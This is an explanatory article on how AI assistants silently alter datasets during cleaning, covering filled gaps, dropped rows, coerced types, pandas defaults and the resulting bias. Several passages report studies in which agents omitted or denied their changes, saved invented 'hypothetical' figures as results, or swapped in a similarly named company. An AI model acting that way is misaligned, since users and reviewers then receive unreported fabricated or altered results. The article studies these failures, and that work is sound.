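# Silent changes to data during AI-assisted cleaning: filled gaps, dropped rows, converted values and invented categories

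## What counts as a silent change to someone's data?

Data cleaning means finding and dealing with faults in a set of records before anyone draws conclusions from them. *Data Cleaning* (Van den Broeck, Argeseanu Cunningham and colleagues, 2005), a paper on medical research, describes a cycle of screening the records for oddities, working out what each oddity is, and editing the data. Most oddities are mundane. A survey of a few thousand households will contain skipped questions, a birth date in the future and a family that someone entered twice.

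People have long cleaned data by hand or with their own small programs. Many now give the file to an AI assistant, which may be a chatbot, a spreadsheet feature, or an agent that writes and runs code. The assistant starts from the source file, meaning the data exactly as the user provided it, and has to deal with any faulty entries before it returns a tidier table or the answer to a question. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025), a survey of such systems, treats filling gaps and removing incomplete rows as ordinary steps in preparing data. Either step may be sensible, but it becomes a problem when the user isn't told about it.

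### Rows, columns and gaps

A data file is usually a table. Each row holds one record, such as one employee or one road accident, and each column holds one kind of fact about all the records, such as a salary or a date. Each column also has a type, which determines what software can do with its entries. Software can add up numbers and put dates in order, but it can do little with text beyond comparing and grouping it. If 999 people typed a figure into the salary column and one person typed "about 50,000", many programs will treat the whole column as text and won't be able to calculate the average salary.

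A cell that holds no information may be blank, but people also write NA (for "not available"), a dash, or an impossible number such as -99 in a column of ages. Number codes are the riskiest, because software will average -99 with the real ages unless someone has declared it a code. Third Bit's *Cleaning*, an online lesson on cleaning data with a language model, uses a Canadian database of road collisions in which letters such as U, for unknown, also mark missing information. The lesson explains that such data is messy because different agencies collect it at different times with different tools, and merging ten provincial systems puts ten conventions into one table. *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025) tested general-purpose language models on data preparation and found that they detected empty cells well but struggled when a missing value was written as -1 or a dash.

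### Four ways to change the data

Van den Broeck and colleagues allow only three treatments for a problematic value, which are correcting it, deleting it or leaving it alone. They add that an impossible value should never be left alone, but correcting it requires a source for the correct value. Their researchers could go back to the original form, look for corroboration in related measurements, or ask the person who took the measurement. An assistant with one uploaded file can check the other columns and ask the user, but it can't consult the original form. This creates strong pressure to rely on the file alone, and the resulting changes fall into four groups.

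Imputation means putting an estimated value where one is missing, and official statisticians do it routinely. The Census Bureau's *Imputation of Unreported Data Items* describes what the bureau does when someone in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, will not state their weekly earnings. If the person's other answers don't supply the figure, the bureau copies the earnings reported by someone similar in age, race, sex, usual hours, occupation and education. Statisticians call this method the hot deck.

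Row dropping means removing whole records from the data or leaving them out of a calculation. According to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*, 15,841 Covid-19 cases in England did not reach the daily figures between 25 September and 2 October 2020 because some files of positive test results exceeded a maximum size. A program that skips blank cells when it averages a column also drops rows in this sense, since it leaves the file intact but excludes the people with blanks from the average. In statistics, complete-case analysis means using only the records with no missing value in the columns the analysis needs.

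Type coercion means forcing a column into one type, such as number or date, so that entries that don't fit are altered or become missing. Conversion is often harmless. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting "7th April 2021" as "20210407" among the standard tasks of data cleaning, and this loses no information. But some conversions damage data. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) describes how Excel by default turns the gene name SEPT2 into "2-Sep", and the identifier 2310009E13 into the number 2.31E+13, from which nobody can recover the original. A follow-up paper, *Gene name errors*, cites a screen of 18 journals in which 704 of 3,597 publications with Excel gene lists contained such errors. Because of these errors, the committee that names human genes eventually planned to rename the affected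 genes.

An invented label is a category that the assistant assigns to a record when neither the source file nor the user supplied it for that record. Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, gave several models 100 records of emergency calls with planted errors. One record had an empty cell in a column where every other record held a 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled it with "Unknown". This is a mild case, but the column now has a category that nobody who collected the data used.

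Imputation and invented labels overlap when the estimated value is a category. Third Bit gives a hypothetical example in which 40% of the entries in a weather column are missing and a model suggests filling them with "Clear", the most common value. These entries would be harder to notice than "Unknown" because they would look exactly like the clear days that police officers recorded.

### What makes a change silent

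A change is silent when the assistant's report to the user does not mention it. The report is the text the assistant writes to accompany its result, however long it is, and does not include the code. For example, if an assistant writes and runs a program that deletes every incomplete row, then replies with only an average, the deletion is silent even though anyone who opened the program could find it.

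A change can count as silent even when the assistant has shown its work, because the person reading the answer may be unable to check it. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* that the answer often goes to someone who cannot reconstruct the computation, such as a compliance reviewer or a specialist in another field. They also describe a case in which trial accounts are excluded according to the written explanation but included in the query, a mismatch that someone reading only the explanation cannot notice.

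The statement "I cleaned the data first" doesn't identify any particular change, so every change made during the cleaning remains silent. If a reply discloses 50 deleted rows but omits a conversion, the conversion is silent. Whether a change is silent depends on whether the reply reports it, regardless of whether the change was intentional or whether the user would have approved it or had forbidden it.

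*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) applied much the same test to agents that damaged databases. An automatic scorer checked whether the agent's final report contained the name of the thing it had changed. It flagged 172 of 739 damaging trials because there was no report, or the report denied any change or named nothing that had changed. The researchers then read the 49 suspect written reports themselves and found that 23 were accurate, which left 149 trials (20.2%) without a usable account. In 123 of those the agent had written no report, nearly always because it had run out of turns. Of the 616 reports that agents did write, at least 26 (4.2%) missed or denied the change, so outright omission was fairly rare when there was a report. But a report could pass the automatic check just by naming the affected table, and a user with a salary file needs to know which cells changed,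 how many, and to what.

Silent changes differ from silent errors, a term already common in research on data agents. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any plausible but wrong output that arrives without a sign of failure. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that had to set two top-five rankings side by side instead paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, producing a neat table of 25 rows. The answer is wrong, though the agent altered no entry and lost none. In another, an agent lost a whole year of data while combining two tables, which is both a silent error and a case of dropped rows. Some changes do no harm. In the emergency-call study, one repair filled the empty cell with the median of its column, and the estimate was right because every other value was 1. The system also recorded the repair in a change log. Without that entry, and with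 no mention in the reply, the repair would have been a silent change that happened to be correct.

### Between reported cleaning and fabrication

Human analysts were making silent changes to data well before AI. Van den Broeck and colleagues wrote in 2005 that medical papers rarely mentioned how their data had been cleaned, and that people had long seen data cleaning as a suspect activity, close to manipulation.

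Census records are a clear example of respectable cleaning. IPUMS's *Introduction to data editing and allocation*, the guide to a large archive of American census records, describes edits to most of the archive's variables. The records carry flags that show what happened to a value. A 0 means nobody altered it. In the 1950 file, a 6 means the original was missing and a hot deck supplied the value, and a 5 means the original was illegible. In the 1990 file, the hot deck for income put everyone aged 65 or over into one age group, so a person of 85 could receive the income of someone of 66 who still had a job. Researchers who study the very old can use the flags to find and exclude incomes filled in this way.

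At the other extreme is wholesale fabrication, where the assistant replaces the user's dataset with an invented one. It might fail to open a staff list and generate a thousand plausible employees instead. Silent changes fall between these extremes. The assistant works on the right file and most of the values are genuine, but some are not, or some records are missing, and no marker like the census flag shows where.

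The rules on scientific misconduct draw a similar line for human researchers. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) defines fabrication as making up data or results. Falsification includes "changing or omitting data" so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Honest error counts as neither. The rule wasn't written for software, but its terms help classify silent changes. Dropping rows without telling the user resembles falsification in its effect. A filled cell is harder to classify, because an estimate flagged as one is ordinary statistics, but without the flag it is, for the person reading the table, a made-up data point.

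### Three reasons why values go missing

The harm done by filling or dropping a missing value depends largely on why it was missing. The statistician Donald Rubin sorted the reasons into three classes in 1976, and the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains each using the example of a weighing scale.

Values are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap is the same for every record. For example, a scale's battery may run out, leaving some objects unweighed through bad luck. These gaps reduce the information available but otherwise do little harm.

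Values are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, with the surface recorded each time. The name misleads newcomers because the gaps do follow a pattern, but among weighings on the same type of surface, they occur by chance.

Values are missing not at random when neither description fits, usually because the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the recorded weights will be too light on average. This is usually hard to detect from the file, because the evidence would be in the missing values. Third Bit's weather column may be an example. Officers at a collision in a snowstorm may be too busy to complete the form, so bad weather could itself cause the gaps, and "Clear" would then be an especially bad guess.

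Salaries, too, tend to be missing for reasons related to their size. In *Trouble in the Tails?* (2019), Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues linked Current Population Survey answers to administrative earnings records, which showed what people who had declined to answer earned. The lowest and highest earners were the most likely to decline. Most simple fixes for missing values are safe only when the values are missing completely at random, which is seldom a reasonable assumption for pay.

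### One file as an example

Imagine a company with two offices and 1,000 employees. Its staff list has one row per employee, with columns for office and salary. Everyone in Office A earns 40,000 and everyone in Office B earns 80,000, but the several people who typed in the salaries did not all do it the same way.

| Office | Employees | True salary | What the salary cell contains |
|---|---|---|---|
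| A | 450 | 40,000 | 40000 |
| A | 50 | 40,000 | blank |
| B | 250 | 80,000 | 80000 |
| B | 250 | 80,000 | 80k |

The true average salary is 60,000, and the true gap between the offices is 40,000. The column of true salaries is included for the reader. It is not in the source file, and neither the user nor the assistant has seen it.

The file has two faults. The first is 50 blanks, which are missing values and occur only in Office A. They are missing at random, because the file records the office and everyone in Office A earns the same, so a blank there cannot depend on pay. The second is 250 entries of "80k", which any person reads as 80,000 but software that requires a number treats as text. These values are still in the file, and they become missing only if something forces the column into numbers.

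The user uploads the file and asks for the average salary. The request contains no instruction about the blanks or about "80k".

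## How does an assistant change a dataset without saying so?

An assistant can change a dataset in two ways. It may write and run a program that makes the changes, sometimes through default settings that don't appear in the code. Or the language model behind the assistant may write out the values directly as text. The difference matters because a reviewer can read a program and run it again.

Assistants that write code often use pandas, a Python library for working with tables. It usually marks a missing value as NaN, short for "not a number", and each command has its own rules for handling NaN. The official documentation describes these rules, and most of them suit an analyst who knows them, but someone who reads only the assistant's reply may never learn that a rule applied.

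### What common pandas commands do

| Step | What disappears or appears | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a CSV file | Entries such as NA, None and NULL become missing | None |
| Reading with `on_bad_lines='skip'` | Lines with too many entries disappear | None (the default setting stops with an error) |
| Converting with `errors='coerce'` | Entries that don't fit the type become missing | None (the default setting stops with an error) |
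| `dropna` | Rows with a missing value disappear | None |
| `fillna` | New values appear in the gaps | None |
| `mean` | Missing values drop out of the calculation | None |
| `groupby` | Records with no group disappear from the result | None |
| `merge` | Records with no match in the other table disappear | None |

When pandas reads a CSV file, it treats blank cells as missing, along with a list of codes that includes "NA", "N/A", "NULL" and "None". In a column of allergies, "None" is an answer, but pandas turns it into a gap, even if the column is declared as text. A dash and the number -99 are not on the list, so pandas leaves them as they are.

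Reading a file can also change values that aren't missing. Zip codes and account numbers that begin with zeros lose those zeros because pandas reads them as ordinary numbers, according to its release notes, *What's new in 3.1.0* (2026). For example, the Massachusetts zip code 02139 becomes 2139.

If a salary in a CSV file is typed as 80,000 without quotation marks, the comma splits it in two and gives the line one entry too many. By default, pandas stops with an error when it reads such a line. The setting `on_bad_lines='warn'` skips the line and prints a warning, and `'skip'` drops it without one. The warning appears only in the program's output, so the user learns of it only if the assistant passes it on.

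The pandas command `to_numeric` converts a column of text to numbers. By default, it stops with an error at an entry such as "80k". With `errors='coerce'`, it replaces every entry it can't convert with NaN and continues. Conversion can also produce a wrong value instead of a gap. Until the October release, the pandas command for converting text to lengths of time ignored the "PM" in "3:25:00 PM" and returned three hours and 25 minutes. It now stops with an error.

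Unless the code names particular columns, `dropna` removes every row with a gap in any column. In an example from pandas' *Working with missing data*, a table of three rows has two gaps, each in a different row, and `dropna` leaves one row. In a household survey, an unanswered question about pets could leave a family out of the average income calculation.

The `fillna` command instead puts a value in each gap. The value may be zero, the column's average or anything else the code specifies. A related command copies down the last recorded value, so in a staff list, someone with a missing salary would get the salary of the person in the row above. Another command estimates gaps from the values on either side, and its result depends heavily on the method. In an example from the pandas documentation, a column starts at 0.25, has two gaps, and continues with 4, 12.2 and 14.4. The default method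 draws a straight line and puts 1.5 in the first gap. Three alternatives put 0.67, -0.87 and -7.66 there, although every recorded value is positive. The filled column doesn't show which method the program used or which values are estimates.

When pandas computes an average, it skips missing values by default, whereas many functions in NumPy, a separate library for numerical work, return NaN if any value is missing. NaN is useless as a number, but it shows that data is missing. When pandas sums a column, it counts missing values as zero, so a column with no values adds up to 0.0. When a program adds one column to another, however, the result is missing in any row where either value is missing. If it adds salary and bonus to get total pay, anyone with a blank bonus has no total pay, and a later average of total pay skips them.

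Grouping has a similar effect, because pandas by default leaves out every record with a blank in the column used for grouping. The tutorial *Pandas Groupby Warning* gives the example of a table of 8 million dollars in sales, grouped by region and customer segment. Records with no segment account for 890,000 dollars in the United States and 91,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Unless the code includes `dropna=False`, the grouped table omits these records and adds up to only 7,019,000 dollars, though it looks complete.

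Filters can drop records with missing values. If a person's salary is missing (NaN), the conditions "more than 50,000" and "50,000 or less" are both false, so that person appears in neither list. The two lists combined then contain fewer people than the dataset. The October release of pandas added a filtering method that can raise an error when a condition has no answer, but only if the code enables that option.

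Joining two tables with pandas' `merge` keeps only the records that appear in both, unless the code specifies otherwise. If a program joins a staff list to a list of parking permits and then averages the salaries, the average covers only permit holders. A join can also add rows, since an employee with two permits will appear twice. Errors from earlier steps can also cause a join to lose records. pandas raises an error when a program tries to match a column of numbers with a column of text, so the program may turn the numbers back into text. If a zip code lost its leading zero when it was stored as a number, it is now "2139", which doesn't match "02139", and the record is dropped.

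### How 60,000 becomes 54,286

Three of these steps are enough to produce a wrong answer from the staff list in the previous section. The list has 1,000 employees, with 50 blank salaries in Office A and 250 salaries in Office B typed as "80k".

1. The program reads the file. The 50 blanks become missing, and because of the "80k" entries the salary column stays text.
2. The program converts the column with `errors='coerce'`. The 700 plain figures become numbers, and the 250 entries of "80k" become missing, like the blanks.
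3. The program averages the column and skips the 300 missing values. It adds 450 salaries of 40,000 to 250 salaries of 80,000, which makes 38,000,000, and divides by 700. The result is 54,286.

No step raises an error or prints a warning. The table still has 1,000 rows, so counting rows doesn't reveal the problem. If the assistant replies "The average salary is 54,286", the figure is 5,714 too low, and nothing in the reply shows that the average excludes 300 people. One more line of code to count the salaries in the average would have returned 700.

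Small differences in the code lead to different answers. A program that sums the payroll gets 38 million instead of the true 60 million, because missing salaries count as zero. If it then divides that total by all 1,000 rows, it reports an average of 38,000, which is less than anyone in the company earns. If it fills the gaps with the column's average after the conversion, it assigns an estimate of 54,286 to 250 people whose pay was correct in the file, and no blank cells remain to show the change.

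An assistant may add `errors='coerce'` because an earlier attempt failed. Without that setting, the conversion stops with an error at an entry like "80k", and the agent reads the error message and revises its program. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* lists this kind of error handling among the ways such agents correct themselves. The agent could repair the entry by reading the "k" as thousands. It could also add the coerce setting, which lets the program run but replaces the 250 salaries with missing values. In both cases, the user may see only the final answer and not the error message.

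### When an error becomes a zero

Programmers often write code that keeps going when something fails. A `try`/`except` block tries one action and does something else if that causes an error. A column check skips a calculation if the column it needs is missing. Both are useful, but they can let a program output a number where it would otherwise have shown an error.

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 recorded runs in which three models worked on files and databases. One task asked for the number and average age of customers in a short CSV file. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 22 of 30 runs, but in 21 of those its first attempt was wrong because it assumed a column name such as "age" when the file used "AGE_YRS". Its programs contained column checks or `try`/`except` blocks, so instead of stopping with an error at the missing column, they ran to the end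 and recorded an average age of 0.0, or 0 customers.

Maverick then read back the file it had written, identified 0.0 as an impossible average age, looked at the actual column names and corrected the program. This is encouraging because nobody had to point out the mistake. But the correction depended on the answer being absurd. An average salary of 54,286 would pass the same check because it is an ordinary salary.

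Zeros can also come from filters that match nothing. IBM's Granite 4 Small, a much smaller model, sometimes guessed how a database wrote its region codes, for example "SW", and reported the resulting zero without checking it. Zero was the correct answer in some versions of the tasks, so a model couldn't assume that every zero was a mistake. DeepSeek V3.1 did better on one such task. It listed the region codes in the database before filtering in 27 of 30 runs, and it answered correctly in all 30.

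The same model did worse when it looked at less of the data. On a task with four CSV files and six questions, DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 runs, and in every failed run it had previewed only the first few lines of each file and guessed what the rest contained. When asked about the region "East", for example, it sometimes included the Northeast and Southeast, which the file treated as separate regions. Similarly, if the first "80k" in the staff list is on line 600, an assistant that previews ten lines has no reason to expect it.

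Roig also found that when a question concerned a company that wasn't in the database, DeepSeek V3.1 and Maverick sometimes used a company with a similar name. They often mentioned the swap in their working, but someone who opened only the output file of figures would see a number for the wrong company. In an easier version of the task, Roig told the model to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 for a company that wasn't there. DeepSeek's average score rose from about 16 correct runs in 30 to about 26. Roig added both instructions at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

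### Why an unchanged row count is not enough

A system can have explicit rules against losing data and still lose some. *QUIETT* (Najpande, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model cleans a table once, before anyone asks a question about it. One of the system's stated aims is to preserve everything in the original. The model first looks for problems in the table, then writes a plan, and the system carries out the plan with ready-made operations or with code the model writes.

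The researchers instruct the code-writing model not to drop rows unless the task explicitly requires it, and to keep the original value when it can't interpret an entry. They also give it sample code to imitate. One sample extracts part of a text and restores the original wherever the extraction fails. Another converts a column of dates with `errors='coerce'` but doesn't restore the originals, so a model that follows it will keep every row but lose every date that pandas can't read.

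The system checks the code's output before accepting it. The expected columns must exist, no new column may contain only missing values, and the number of rows must stay the same unless the step is meant to change it. If the code repeatedly fails these checks, the system keeps the original column. These checks are sensible, but a date column in which 999 of 1,000 entries have become missing would pass all three, as would the staff list's salary column, with its 700 numbers and 300 gaps.

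Two other features of the design make such losses harder to notice. The prompts contain at most the first 50 rows of a table, and the planning step sees only three, so the model may write a conversion without having seen the entries that will break it. The planning instructions also call for removing an original column from the finished table when the new columns hold all of its information. If the model judges that a parsed date fully replaces the original text, it removes the text, and the finished table has nothing to compare the gaps with. The source file still has the dates.

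Najpande and colleagues checked whether their cleaned tables stayed faithful to the originals. They found that 86% of the values in the new tables matched a source cell exactly and the other 14% followed from source cells by a fixed rule. This is good evidence that the system rarely invents values. The check is little help in detecting lost values, because it covers only values in the new tables and would not catch a date that had become missing.

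After cleaning, models answered questions better on 60% of the ordinary web tables and worse on 9%. Type conversion caused 18% of the cases that got worse, or between 1% and 2% of all the tables. This figure leaves out any damage, such as a lost date, that didn't affect a test question.

### When the model writes the values itself

A language model can also write a table directly, as it would write a paragraph. If a user pastes in a list and asks for a tidy version, the model may generate every cell of the new table as new text. Most cells will usually be correct copies, but any of them could differ from the original.

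In some of the runs that Roig studied, DeepSeek V3.1 had to copy two lines from a text file into another file. In 3 of 30 runs it left off the full stops at the ends of the lines, although the text it had just read had them and nobody had asked for the change. The lines were dummy Latin, so the change mattered little, but the same trimming in a column of product codes could make one product look like another.

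Larger departures occurred when a model skipped the calculation or couldn't get its program to work. Granite 4 Small failed all 30 runs of the customer-age task because it read the file and estimated the answers instead of running code. In a related task it reported a total of 305,460 when the correct figure was 920,968. In another run of that task, Granite's programs kept failing, and it wrote down 191.34, the sum of two numbers it had typed into its own failed test code (123.45 and 67.89). After similar trouble with the customer file, Maverick proposed a "hypothetical example" of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, then saved those figures as its answer. The last two cases are closer to fabrication than to cleaning, but the saved files looked like any other result.

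Working by hand can also succeed. In one run, Maverick picked out 12 orders by reading the data, added them up in prose and got the right total. But work done this way is harder to check. When code contains `errors='coerce'`, a reviewer can find that line, see that it treats every "80k" the same way, and rerun the program to count the entries that became missing. A model that retypes the staff list could write 80000 for one "80k" and 8000 for another, and fill one blank with 40000 while leaving the next one empty. No line of code would show these inconsistencies, because no general rule produced them.

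The same applies when a model fills in a column of categories. Suppose the staff list also had free-text job descriptions, and the user asked the assistant to add a department for each person. The model might assign one caretaker to "Facilities" and another, hundreds of rows later, to "Maintenance", because it classified each description separately. If a program sends the descriptions to the model one at a time, a reviewer can read the program and see the request for a department, but not the reasons for any particular choice.

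Asking the model to explain its changes afterwards doesn't solve the problem. It can generate a plausible rule, such as "I used the average for the office", that may not match what it did in every row.

An assistant can also combine the two routes in one program. In some of its successful runs on the customer file, DeepSeek V3.1 read all of the data and then typed it into the program as a block of text, instead of having the program open the file. All 30 of its answers were correct, and the file had only about 75 lines. But if a model miscopies a value this way, the calculation can still look correct to a reviewer, and rerunning the program repeats the error. To find it, the reviewer has to compare the copy with the source file cell by cell.

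## How do dropped rows and converted values bias a result?

The average salary calculated from the staff list was 5,714 too low because the calculation left out 300 people, 250 of them from the better-paid office. A short formula gives the size of such an error for any average and any pattern of missing values.

### The error of an average

For each record, R is 1 if the calculation uses the record's value and 0 if it doesn't. X is the true value, here the salary, whether or not the file contains it. E( ) is the average over all records, used or not, so E(X) is the true average salary and E(R) is the share of records that the calculation uses.

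Multiplying R by X keeps the used salaries and turns the others into zeros. E(RX) is therefore the sum of the used salaries divided by the number of all records. The complete-case average divides the same sum by the number of used records only, so it equals E(RX) / E(R). Subtracting the true average gives the error:

E(RX) / E(R) − E(X) = [E(RX) − E(R) × E(X)] / E(R)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and X. It is positive if records with high values are more likely to be used, negative if records with low values are, and zero if use and value are unrelated. In words:

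error of the complete-case average = covariance between being recorded and the value / share recorded

In the staff list, the 700 usable salaries add up to 38,000,000. Dividing by all 1,000 staff gives an E(RX) of 38,000. The share recorded (0.7) times the true average (60,000) is 42,000, so the covariance is 38,000 − 42,000 = −4,000. Dividing the covariance by 0.7 gives −5,714, the difference between the average of the usable salaries (54,286) and the true average.

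Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this formula and stresses that it needs no assumption about probability, since it only rearranges the definition of an average. The formula does require the recorded values to be correct. If a conversion has also changed some of them, the total error is the formula's result plus the average error in the values used.

Meng also splits the error into three factors: the correlation between being recorded and the value, a term for the share of records missing, and the spread of the values. For the staff list these are −0.436, 0.655 and 20,000, and their product is again −5,714. The number of employees affects the error only through the share recorded, so a company a hundred times larger with the same pattern of typing would get the same wrong average.

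A large file therefore offers little protection. If the 300 people left out had been chosen at random, the average would typically be off by about 400. Given who was actually left out, the 700 salaries are about as informative as 12 drawn at random. Meng found a similar effect in polling before the 2016 American presidential election. The correlation between being recorded and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005, but at that level answers from 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

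### Same missing people, different questions

Whether the loss of those 300 people matters depends on what the user wants to know.

| Question | True answer | Answer from the 700 remaining rows |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary | 60,000 | 54,286 |
| Median salary | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of staff in Office B | 50% | 36% |
| Gap between the offices' averages | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The median, the salary in the middle of the ranking, is distorted much more than the average. The third row doesn't involve pay, and the office column had no faults. That row's answer is wrong only because the program deleted people for a fault in a different column.

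The gap between the offices is still correct. The calculation uses 90% of the salaries in Office A and 50% of those in Office B, but within each office the people left out earn the same on average as the people who remain. The covariance inside each office is therefore zero, and each office's average is right. The company average is wrong because Office A is overrepresented in the 700 rows.

Suppose instead that half of Office B earned 70,000, typed in full, and the other half earned 90,000, typed as "90k". The office's true average would still be 80,000, but the same conversion would remove all the higher salaries. The office's average would fall to 70,000, and the gap would shrink to 30,000. This could easily happen in a real company if one clerk entered the managers' pay and another entered everyone else's.

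### When is it safe to leave incomplete records out?

When values are missing completely at random, the covariance between whether a row is kept and its value is zero apart from chance, so dropping rows reduces precision but does not systematically bias the result. The loss of precision can still be large if the program deletes every row with any gap. In a survey of 20 questions, with a random 5% of answers missing from each, only about 36% of respondents have a complete row.

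Dropping rows is safe in more cases when the analysis is a regression. A regression estimates how an outcome, such as salary, varies with one or more predictors, such as office or age. The pay gap between the offices is the result of a regression with office as the only predictor. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, explain that for most regression models, complete-case analysis is unbiased if the chance of a complete record doesn't depend on the outcome once the predictors are taken into account. The staff list meets this condition for a regression of salary on office, because blanks and "80k" entries are more common in some offices than others but are unrelated to pay within an office.

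The rule holds even in some cases where values are missing not at random. According to *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* (Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014), a predictor may be missing because of its own value, as long as the gaps are unrelated to the outcome among otherwise similar people. Suppose a study examines how blood pressure varies with income, and high earners often refuse to state their income. Dropping them does not bias the estimated relationship if, among people with the same income, those who refuse have the same blood pressure as those who answer. Hughes and colleagues therefore reject the common belief that multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times and combines the results, is always better than leaving out incomplete records.

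Dropping rows with missing outcomes can bias a result, depending on why the outcomes are missing. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* (2022), a guide for medical trials, describes three cases. If whether an outcome is missing depends only on which treatment the patient received, comparing only the patients with known outcomes is unbiased. If it depends on the outcome itself, for instance because the sickest patients stop coming to appointments, the comparison is generally biased. If it depends on other characteristics, such as age, the comparison may be biased and needs checking.

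In an ordinary pay survey, dropping people who don't report their pay can bias a regression of pay on education. Bollinger and colleagues found that the lowest and highest earners are the most likely to withhold their pay, so whether people are dropped depends on their pay, which is the outcome.

Dropping incomplete records instead of filling the gaps can change a finding. *Socioeconomic factors associated with multimorbidity among undocumented migrants* (2026) examined health in Geneva and reported each analysis both ways. Gaining legal status was significantly associated with cardiovascular disease in the complete cases, but the association disappeared after multiple imputation. For mental health, an association appeared only after imputation. The researchers trusted the imputed results more because people's legal status at the start affected whether they had missing data. The true associations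 are unknown, but a reader who saw only one version would not have known that the conclusion depended on how the gaps were handled.

### Reading "80k" correctly

The larger fault in the staff list is easy to repair by having the program read "80k" as 80,000. It then has 950 usable salaries, which add up to 58,000,000 and average 61,053, so the result is now 1,053 too high. The formula gives the same error, since the covariance is 58,000 − 0.95 × 60,000 = 1,000, and dividing by 0.95 gives 1,053. The error has changed sign because the only people still missing are 50 from the lower-paid office.

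Converting values carelessly can do more damage than losing them. If the program strips out everything except digits, "80k" becomes 80, and 250 people appear to earn 80 a year.

| Treatment of "80k" | Salaries used | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes missing | 700 | 54,286 | −5,714 |
| Becomes 80,000 | 950 | 61,053 | +1,053 |
| Becomes 80 | 950 | 40,021 | −19,979 |

The second and third treatments use the same number of salaries, so counting the usable values wouldn't distinguish them, but checking the smallest salary would.

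Reading "80k" correctly still leaves an error, because the 50 missing salaries aren't in the file. An assistant could estimate them from the rest of Office A, but that adds an assumption about people whose pay it hasn't seen. Either way, the user needs to know that 50 are missing. With that count and a plausible range of pay, anyone can work out how much the gaps could matter. If each of the 50 earns between 40,000 and 80,000, the true average lies between 60,000 and 62,000. If all 300 salaries were missing, the same pay range would put the average between 50,000 and 62,000.

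A problem similar to the "80k" one occurred in real medical records. Breger, Selby and colleagues (2023), in *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*, re-examined a British database of Covid-19 patients that the health service had already cleaned with a program. Some laboratories had reported low levels of troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, as "<3", "<5" or "<10", meaning below what the equipment could measure. The program couldn't read the symbol as part of a number and turned these entries into gaps, which would have lost about 6% of the troponin results. Because all the lost results were healthy ones, the values were missing not at random, and an analysis of the rest would overstate how many patients had strained hearts.

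The same program also recorded many women's sex as unknown. The form's codes were 0 for women and 1 for men, but one hospital had entered 1 for men and 2 for women, and the program didn't recognise the 2. When Breger and colleagues corrected this, the number of patients recorded as women rose from 1,162 to 2,064. Before the correction, almost all the patients that hospital contributed to any analysis by sex were men, so a difference between men and women could have been partly a difference between hospitals.

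### The spreadsheet that ran out of rows

In the autumn of 2020, 15,841 Covid-19 cases dropped out of England's daily figures because Public Health England, the agency that collected test results, used Excel's older XLS format, which holds at most 65,536 rows. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) describes how the records beyond that limit failed to transfer, so the official figures missed between 15% and 20% of new cases. Patients still received their results, but the contact tracing service, which asked infected people whom they had met and advised those contacts to isolate, received the same incomplete data. About 48,000 contacts were not called in time.

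The agency found the fault overnight on 2 to 3 October. The published daily count had averaged 4,853 over the previous week. It rose to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October as the missing cases were added.

This loss seems to have been close to random. Fetzer and Graeber found that the number of cases lost in an area was unrelated to its population or to the earlier course of its epidemic. An average calculated from the remaining cases, such as their average age, might therefore have been nearly right. The total count was still too low, because missing rows lower a count even if they were lost at random. Somebody was also supposed to phone the person recorded in each missing row.

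The amount of harm that followed is in dispute. Fetzer and Graeber used the accident as a natural experiment and compared 315 local areas that it had affected to different degrees. Areas with more late referrals went on to have more infections and deaths. They estimated that the accident caused between 126,836 and 185,188 additional infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths. They warned against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread between areas and don't grow in proportion to their causes. In the 2021 version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, they associated proper tracing with 63% fewer later infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks.

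Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, compared the affected cases, 15,861 by their count, with 43,742 cases from the same days that had transferred normally. Tracing finished three days later on average for the affected group. Among people outside the household who had met someone infected by one of the original cases, 7.9% caught the virus, against 5.9% in the comparison group. But infections overall were no higher, and hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly.

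Findlater and colleagues suggest that the earlier estimate was too high. It relied on regional totals at a time when infections were already rising, and it identified affected cases by their test dates, 20 to 27 September, whereas Findlater's team had the actual list of cases. But their method covers only contacts whom patients named, and tracing was complete for only about half of these. Deaths were also so rare that they could have missed a small difference. The direct records make the very large estimates hard to accept, but they don't rule out some harm. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (2025), a rapid review, rated the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive.

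### Gene names that became dates

When Excel turns gene names into dates, every row stays in place, but the affected genes are lost later, when software looks them up by name and finds no gene called "2-Sep". The same genes are lost each time because their names resemble a month. Their absence changes almost nothing in a summary of twenty thousand genes, but a study of the septins, the family that includes SEPT2, loses the genes it is about.

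Some entries also become ambiguous. MARC1 and MARCH1 are different genes, but both turn into 1 March. *Gene Updater* (2022) reports that its tool for restoring such names couldn't repair these dates unless the file had another column that identified the gene.

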